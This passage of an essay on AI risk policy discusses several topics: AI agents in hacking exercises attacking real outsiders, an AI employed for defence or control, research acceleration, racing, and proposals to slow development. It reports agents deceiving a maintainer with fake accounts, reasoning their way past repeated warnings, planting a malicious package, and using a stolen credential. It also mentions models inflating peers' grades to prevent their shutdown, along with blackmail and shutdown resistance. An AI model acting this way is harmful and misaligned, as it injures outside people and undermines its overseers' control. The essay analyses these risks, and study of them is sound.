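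Researchers added up to 16 clarifications indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. Even with all 16, the model continued the attack in every run. When asked separately, it usually said that the attack was outside the task and would harm a real person. The researchers then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", and the model continued in only 3 of 25 runs.

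The model's reasons for calling the maintainer simulated were often poor. One was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers use such assistants. Järviniemi and colleagues collected 15 kinds of invalid argument from the models they tested, all supporting the conclusion that would let the attack go ahead. They call this a form of "motivated reasoning". People reason this way too, but the researchers think the motive in this case was probably to finish the assigned task.

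That explanation fits the evidence better than a human-like drive. Nobody was threatening to shut the model down, so it had no need to protect itself. It sought the maintainer's approval through deception, not force or threats, and that approval would have been useful only for reaching the flag. The model may have learned from human writing how to use fake accounts, but knowing how to deceive someone doesn't imply wanting to dominate them. The attack can be explained without any other motive, though one remains possible because a model's written reasoning can be misleading.

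The researchers also put eight models through 100 simulated scenarios in which they could attack someone outside the task:

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason it gave when it held back |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Outside the task or harmful |
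| Opus 5 | 1% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Outside the task or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Outside the task or harmful |

GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code, mainly because it saw no workable way to do it. A more skilled model with the same attitude might score much worse. The low rates for newer Anthropic models are encouraging, but these models also suspected much more often that their conduct was being tested. GPT-6 Astra's rate is hard to interpret because it stated in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fake.

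Anthropic found similar behaviour in four other incidents, in which a configuration error had connected its models to the real internet during hacking exercises. In one, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 systems installed it. The model then used a password or similar credential from one of them to enter a security company's database. It had also tried to find cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number. This was small-scale power-seeking, because the money was only for the exercise. Anthropic found no evidence of goals beyond the assigned task in any of the incidents. An internal research model eventually identified its targets as real and stopped, but it usually continued when researchers reran the episode.

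Zador and LeCun could be right about drives and still underestimate accidents, because these agents attacked outsiders without needing a drive to dominate. The incidents don't show that a permanent loss of control is likely, because the agents were doing hacking exercises without their usual safeguards, and in the British case people stopped them quickly. But a failure that UK AISI said was "largely theoretical" until recently has now happened with real targets.

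### Keeping the strongest models inside companies

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates at the two companies. The sources said many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely, and that these models had been difficult or impossible to control in some internal tests. One researcher said that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully". Some insiders think the problem has a technical solution, while others want companies to stop training new models.

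OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements, which could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold models back even at a financial cost, and that it had delayed training a recent model so that it could improve security. Its spokesperson said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

These employees have seen evidence that outsiders haven't, so their fears deserve some weight. But Mills doesn't say what share of the staff agree, and people who talk to reporters may be more worried than their colleagues. Their accounts are evidence that the companies have a serious control problem, but they don't show how likely a catastrophe is.

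Reducing one danger can leave or worsen another. Keeping such models inside the companies, as proposed, would make it harder for criminals to use them. But it would do much less to stop a model from deceiving the staff who work with it, and it would leave a few executives with abilities that nobody else had.

### How misuse and loss of control overlap

People can cause a loss of control on purpose or through neglect. A criminal could tell an agent to copy itself to new computers whenever someone tries to delete it. If the criminal then lost the ability to stop it, misuse would have led to loss of control. The agent would be copying itself because it was instructed to, so it would not need a fear of death.

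An army might also want machines that avoid destruction. Hinton has suggested that a combat robot might benefit from something like fear. *Does AI Dream of Domination?*, an essay on his warnings, replies that a robot with many copies would do better to weigh its losses calmly, as a chess player does before sacrificing a pawn. That is a good objection to building in fear, but a robot that calmly calculates when to retreat would still protect itself when its commander wanted it to. Whether it would also accept a shutdown order depends on how its makers rank that order against the mission.

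Neglect doesn't fit neatly into either category. The British institute intended no harm, so its test wasn't misuse, but it had left internet access open and had no monitoring designed to catch such an attack in progress. A company that skips safety checks to release a product sooner could also cause a loss of control unintentionally.

The overlap matters most for proposals to make AI obedient. A would-be dictator normally needs soldiers, police and officials to carry out orders, and may fail if enough of them refuse. During the August 1991 coup attempt in Moscow, an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within days.

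If a coup needs the cooperation of 20 commanders, and each independently has a 90% chance of obeying, the chance that all 20 obey is only 12%. If copies of one obedient AI did those jobs, the plotters would need to control only that system. AI could also replace the officials who monitor opponents and the workers whose strikes might bring down a government, so the plotters would need far fewer willing people to take power and keep it. In 2019, Bengio warned that AI could concentrate power in one person or organization and said that no person, company or AI should have too much of it.

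Making AI more obedient can reduce the risk of losing control of it but increase the risk that someone uses it to seize power. If greater obedience cut the first risk from 4% to 1% but raised the second from 1% to 5%, people would be worse off overall, assuming the two outcomes are about equally bad and rarely occur together. If the second risk rose only to 2%, they would be better off.

An AI that refused to help with a coup but never resisted being switched off could reduce both risks. Anthropic's constitution asks for roughly this combination, since it lets Claude refuse to do wrong but not sabotage its own correction. But someone who controls the developer could order engineers to train the refusals away, and a model that never resists correction would let them. To prevent this, companies or governments would have to make sure no single person could order such a change.

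## How spending on superintelligence research affects the risk

Extra money, chips and researchers bring powerful AI sooner, so people have less time to guard against misuse and loss of control. But the same resources can go to safety research and to AI that defends people. Whether more spending raises the risk depends on what it funds and on how long people need to find and fix mistakes.

### Time to correct mistakes

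In 2015, Pinker thought that fears of computers running amok had more in common with the Y2K bug, a date fault that many people expected to cripple computers in 2000, than with the Manhattan Project. He wrote that human-level AI was "still the standard 15-to-25 years away", and he expected engineers to add safeguards as they went, with the same common sense they had applied to food processors and table saws. He also doubted that anyone would ever have enough economic reason to build a machine that matched the human mind.

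Pinker's argument depends on slow progress. Bostrom has a simple formula for the speed of progress, which *Superintelligence 6*, a guide to part of his book *Superintelligence*, gives as:

Rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving a system. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. If effort quadruples, the result depends on what happens to the difficulty:

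| Difficulty of further improvement | Speed of improvement |
|---|---|
| Stays the same | 4 times as fast |
| Doubles | Twice as fast |
| Quadruples | No change |
| Rises eightfold | Half as fast |

The formula treats effort as a single quantity, but researchers also need chips to test their ideas. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) uses a simple model in which labour and computing power for experiments matter about equally. In that model, the pace of software improvement rises with the square root of labour if the number of chips stays the same, so four times the labour only doubles the pace. If software normally supplies half of AI progress and larger training runs supply the other half, that doubling makes overall progress 1.5 times as fast.

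Something like this quadrupling has already happened at OpenAI. The company's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that its median researcher used a little over $600 worth of coding agents a day at list prices in mid-August 2026. By October the figure was $2,400, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). But the agents' average running time rose much less, from 3.1 to 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day. Spending is therefore a poor measure of effort, and running time isn't much better, since an agent can run for hours without producing anything useful.

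The agents became more successful between March and October. The share of two-to-four-hour research tasks they completed unaided rose from 23% to 46%, and the share of four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13% to 35%. Researchers changed which tasks they delegated, so part of the increase may come from better choices of task. Results also varied widely by type of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of finished models.

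OpenAI's researchers still complained about the agents' judgment. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, thinks judgment matters less in AI research than in mathematics, because companies care more about whether a method works than why. A system that tries thousands of ideas could therefore make a lot of progress without good judgment. That is plausible for small experiments, but someone still has to choose which ideas to test in an expensive training run.

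The best outside evidence on overall speed comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times their earlier rate. The estimate falls to 1.4 times when the analysis includes other companies' models. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR tentatively credits AI assistance with about 80% of the acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't properly check the reasoning.

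These figures don't show whether progress will keep speeding up. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) focuses on r, roughly the number of times AI software doubles in quality when total research effort doubles. Suppose AI does all the research, and the first doubling in quality takes 12 months. If r is 0.5, the next two doublings take 24 and 48 months. If r is 1, every doubling takes 12 months. If r is 2, the next two take about 8.5 and 6 months. The paper finds that diminishing returns probably wouldn't prevent such an acceleration, but it relies on limited data and simplified models. It finds mixed evidence on whether a shortage of chips would prevent it.

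Pinker was wrong about the pace of AI development, and people now do less of the work themselves than he expected. By Anthropic's own measure, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Claude counts as leading when it completes most of a task from a broad request under human supervision. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts that people will have no time for "slow trial and error" if research speeds up much further.

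His argument would still partly hold if AI has no drives of its own. Such a system wouldn't oppose a repair, so engineers could fix it late, as they can with a table saw. But delay would still do damage. If engineers need six months to find a fault and the company builds a new model every three months, it will have built two more by then, perhaps with the faulty one's help. If the AI does protect its goals, engineers must also finish the repair before it becomes able to stop them.

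### Spending on development and on safety

At $2,400 a day, the median OpenAI researcher would use $600,000 worth of AI agents in 250 working days. That figure is based on the prices customers pay, not OpenAI's own costs, and "researcher" includes managers and people who maintain equipment. It excludes salaries, experiments and the training of new models, so it covers only a small part of what OpenAI spends on development.

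Figures for safety spending are vaguer still. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that Anthropic, which he runs, has always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to studying and addressing risks and informing the public about them, but he doesn't give a number. Any number would depend on what counts as safety. Training a model to follow instructions, for example, makes it less likely to do something its user didn't want, but also makes it worth paying for, so a company could honestly count the work as either safety or development. Investment in data centres is also a poor measure of development spending, since many of the chips are used to serve customers.

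People often argue about the ratio of safety spending to development spending. To see when this ratio matters, suppose dangerous AI arrives once the world has spent $500 billion on development, and making it safe takes $10 billion of research.

| Development per year | Safety per year | Years until dangerous AI | Safety spending by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $1 billion | 5 | $5 billion |
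| $200 billion | $2 billion | 2.5 | $5 billion |
| $100 billion | $2 billion | 5 | $10 billion |
| $50 billion | $1 billion | 10 | $10 billion |

In this example, the risk depends only on the ratio of safety spending to development spending. Doubling both budgets doesn't help, because safety research goes twice as fast but has half as much time before superintelligence is built. Doubling safety spending alone, or halving development spending, allows safety research to finish in time.

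But some research can't go faster however much money it gets. If safety depends on a series of experiments that take four years, each building on the last, then the second row fails even if safety spending rises to $20 billion a year. The outcome then depends on how soon dangerous AI arrives, and therefore on the absolute amount that companies spend on development.

Safety work can also bring that date forward. Reinforcement learning from human feedback helped turn text predictors into assistants that people would pay for, and the revenue can fund larger models. A company with a good reputation for safety may also attract better researchers, who then improve its models. OpenAI hopes an automated AI researcher could work on safety too, but nothing would restrict such a system to safety work.

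Some safety research needs capable models to study. Amodei thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have been of little use, and compares safety research on the models of that time to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He now thinks an extra year or two, if researchers used it well, could greatly reduce the risk. The bacteria comparison is too strong, because Russell's off-switch model and Thornley's theorems didn't need a large AI model. But nobody could have measured blackmail or shutdown resistance in systems that couldn't use email or run commands.

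If AI has no drives of its own, less of the safety budget needs to be spent looking for hidden motives, and more can be spent on unclear instructions and misuse. Customers would pay for some of the work on unclear instructions, because they notice when an agent misunderstands them. They have much less reason to pay for safeguards that stop a stranger from using the same model to design a virus.

### Defensive AI and the computing power it needs

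LeCun claimed that a machine built to neutralize a rogue machine would always win if it had about as much computing power. He based this on a general rule, writing in the *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* that "specialized machines always beat general ones".

Chess programs beat language models at chess, but chess has fixed rules that both sides know. A rogue system could break into a computer, deceive an employee or pay a criminal for help. A defender that specialized in stopping one of these would be little use against the others, and one that covered them all would no longer be very specialized. The attacker also needs to succeed only once. If a network has 200 weak points and the defender stops 99% of attempts at each, an attacker that tries each one once has an 87% chance of getting in.

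This calculation leaves out an advantage defenders have, since they can close a gap before anyone attacks. In April 2026, Anthropic revealed that its unreleased Claude Mythos model could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Whether a software company or a criminal uses such a model first may matter more than which system is specialized, because the company could repair the flaws before the criminal exploits them.

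The condition about computing resources would be easy to meet against a rogue agent hiding on a few stolen servers, because defenders would have far more chips. But if the rogue system is the newest internal model of the company with the most chips, it may already have access to more computing power than any outside defender, and LeCun's claim doesn't cover that case. Governments therefore have a reason to make sure that defenders have enough computing power of their own, and to worry when one company gets far ahead.

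An AI that defends people from other AIs must itself be trustworthy, even if it wins. Zador suggested "protector robots" whose only purpose would be to stop other robots from killing people, and presumed that they would be at least as well armed as the robots they fought. Russell called this idea "frankly terrifying". LeCun also argued that if an AI were clever enough to foil people's attempts to set its objective, people could build an equally powerful AI to set the objective instead. He compared this to a method in which one network produces fake data and another learns to spot the fakes. Bengio answered that the networks that spot fakes tend to be biased, and that a network trained against a fixed one ends up producing a single kind of output. A system trained to satisfy an AI guardian could likewise learn to exploit the guardian's blind spots.

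In experiments, models inflated the grades of other AIs to save them from shutdown, which raises a further doubt about whether a defensive AI would act against a rogue one. A defender with no drives of its own would have no such motive to spare a rogue system, and would not want to keep its weapons after the job was done. It could still attack the wrong target, or obey an owner who used it against political opponents. Its enemies would also mostly be people with AI tools, while LeCun wanted his AI police to have authority only over AI systems.

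### Racing

Axios describes competition between AI companies as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does best by acting selfishly but all of them end up worse off. Suppose two companies each decide whether to test a new model carefully or rush it out. The table gives one company's payoff on an arbitrary scale:

| | Rival tests | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Company tests | 3 | 1 |
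| Company rushes | 4 | 2 |

The company gains a point by rushing, whatever its rival does. The rival faces the same choice, so both rush and get 2, although each would get 3 if both tested. A regulator could change this by fining companies 2 points for rushing. The company would then get 3 by testing instead of 2 by rushing if its rival tests, and 1 instead of 0 if its rival rushes.

More money can draw in more competitors, which makes informal restraint harder because each company has to trust all the others. It also strengthens the selection pressure that Hendrycks describes. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the media scholar Dave Karpf (2026) calls a race for market share between a few unrestrained companies "a recipe for the worst possible outcomes".

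Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, answers that companies can also race to the top by competing on safety. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices persuaded them, and says that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. If a reputation for careful testing were worth 2 points in the table, it would work as well as the fine. But recruits and customers can reward only what they can see, and much of the testing that matters happens inside the company. Amodei also admits to a tension in his strategy, because leading gives a company more influence over its rivals but also "accelerates the field".

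A race between makers of AI without drives would be less dangerous, because a company could withdraw a badly tested model without the model resisting. Rushing would still be harmful. A badly secured test environment was enough to let agents attack Hugging Face, whether or not they wanted power. A government that feared losing the race might also give an obedient system control of weapons before anyone had tested it properly.

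### Chips that pile up during a pause

Some people object that holding back research could make a later jump in AI capability larger. Suppose the world's AI computing power doubles every year while researchers stop improving AI for three years. When they start again, they have eight times as much computing power and can use all of it for their first new model. Without the pause, the same growth would have come in three steps, and researchers could have learned from each. The unused computing power that builds up during a pause is usually called a hardware overhang.

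In Bostrom's formula, an overhang lowers recalcitrance for a while, because the first improvements after the pause need little more than a bigger machine. This happens only once, as a reader commenting on *Superintelligence 6* pointed out. The reader added that AI developers had probably used up any overhang already. The jump also needn't take AI further than it would have gone without a pause. In the example, the eightfold increase arrives after three years either way, so people miss the intermediate steps but have just as much time, which they can spend studying the models they already have.

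A partial restriction may not leave chips idle. On August 7, OpenAI limited where its staff could run its Astra model because of early evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities. Over the following week, the chips allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the drop. This shift weakens the overhang argument, but it also means that a rule about one model may barely slow a company's research overall.

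Limiting the supply of chips during a pause would deal with both problems, although governments would have to verify compliance. How much a sudden jump in capability matters depends partly on whether AI protects itself. A system that protects itself might go from too weak to resist shutdown to strong enough without first making a clumsy attempt that warned its developers. If the system has no drives, the jump would mainly benefit whoever used it first, who might be a general or a criminal.

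### Proposals to slow development

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that they asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that becomes necessary. They didn't ask for an immediate slowdown. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* argues that companies and governments must lay the groundwork in advance, because it will be too late once they need it. It quotes OpenAI as saying that AI may at some point advance so fast that the world will need to slow it.

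By September, some leaders wanted to slow down immediately. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules. Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down: AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and the Hugging Face attack had shown what a group of misaligned agents might do. He worried that a similar group could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

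In November, Amodei outlined legislation that would require companies to assess risks, submit models to outside testing and give independent evaluators roughly the access that employees have. The government could block the release, training or internal use of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. He also proposed that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve future ones. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait itself, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the company might lengthen it over time.

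Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, estimates how much time these waits would buy:

| Waiting period for each new model | Delay before AI fully automates AI research | Delay before AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

These are median results from a forecasting model, and Lifland stresses how uncertain they are. The delays are short partly because a company can keep doing research with its previous model while it waits. Anthropic also postponed a pretraining run by six weeks. In Lifland's model, this delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, which he thinks is a slight underestimate.

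The mathematician Olle Häggström has compared the AI race to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he says that a 14-day wait per generation of Claude is like slowing to 85 km/h when the driver ought to stop. He supposes, for the sake of argument, that AI will reach a critical level after six more generations. The waits would then total 84 days, far less than the extra year or two that Amodei himself wants.

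Lifland would prefer to pause AI research as soon as possible and negotiate an international slowdown with China. He thinks that making the risk very small will take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. If the talks failed and China were determined to race, he would resume development as slowly as the US could without falling behind. Amodei rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", because people would lose the benefits of powerful AI and authoritarian states might build it first. Lifland is more convincing about time, since a 90-day wait is too short if safety needs several years. But his plan depends on China wanting an agreement, and on each side being able to verify it.

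Karpf doesn't think the industry should police itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public when Amodei proposed slowing it. A leading company does benefit from a rule that keeps its rivals from catching up, which is a good reason to let a public body set the waiting periods, but the waits could still be a good idea.

### Bills to ban superintelligence

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would go much further. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and would pause advanced AI development. It has not become law. Reason magazine objected in November 2026 that the bill would cover systems people already use (*Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*). Any such law will cover useful products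 if its list of precursors is broad, or let companies come very close to superintelligence before it applies if the list is narrow.

If AI has no drives of its own, the case for slowing it down or banning it changes. Amodei's speed limit is meant to stop models from building their successors without human intervention or understanding. If the models had no goals to protect, people could still interrupt the process when they noticed a problem, and the speed limit would mainly help them catch errors before successors inherited them. A ban based on ability would also prohibit a superintelligent system that only answered questions and never resisted correction. But that system would give its owner enormous power, so someone who fears dictators more than runaway machines could still support a ban. Uncertainty about drives is another reason to limit ability, because developers can measure a model's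 abilities more reliably than its drives.
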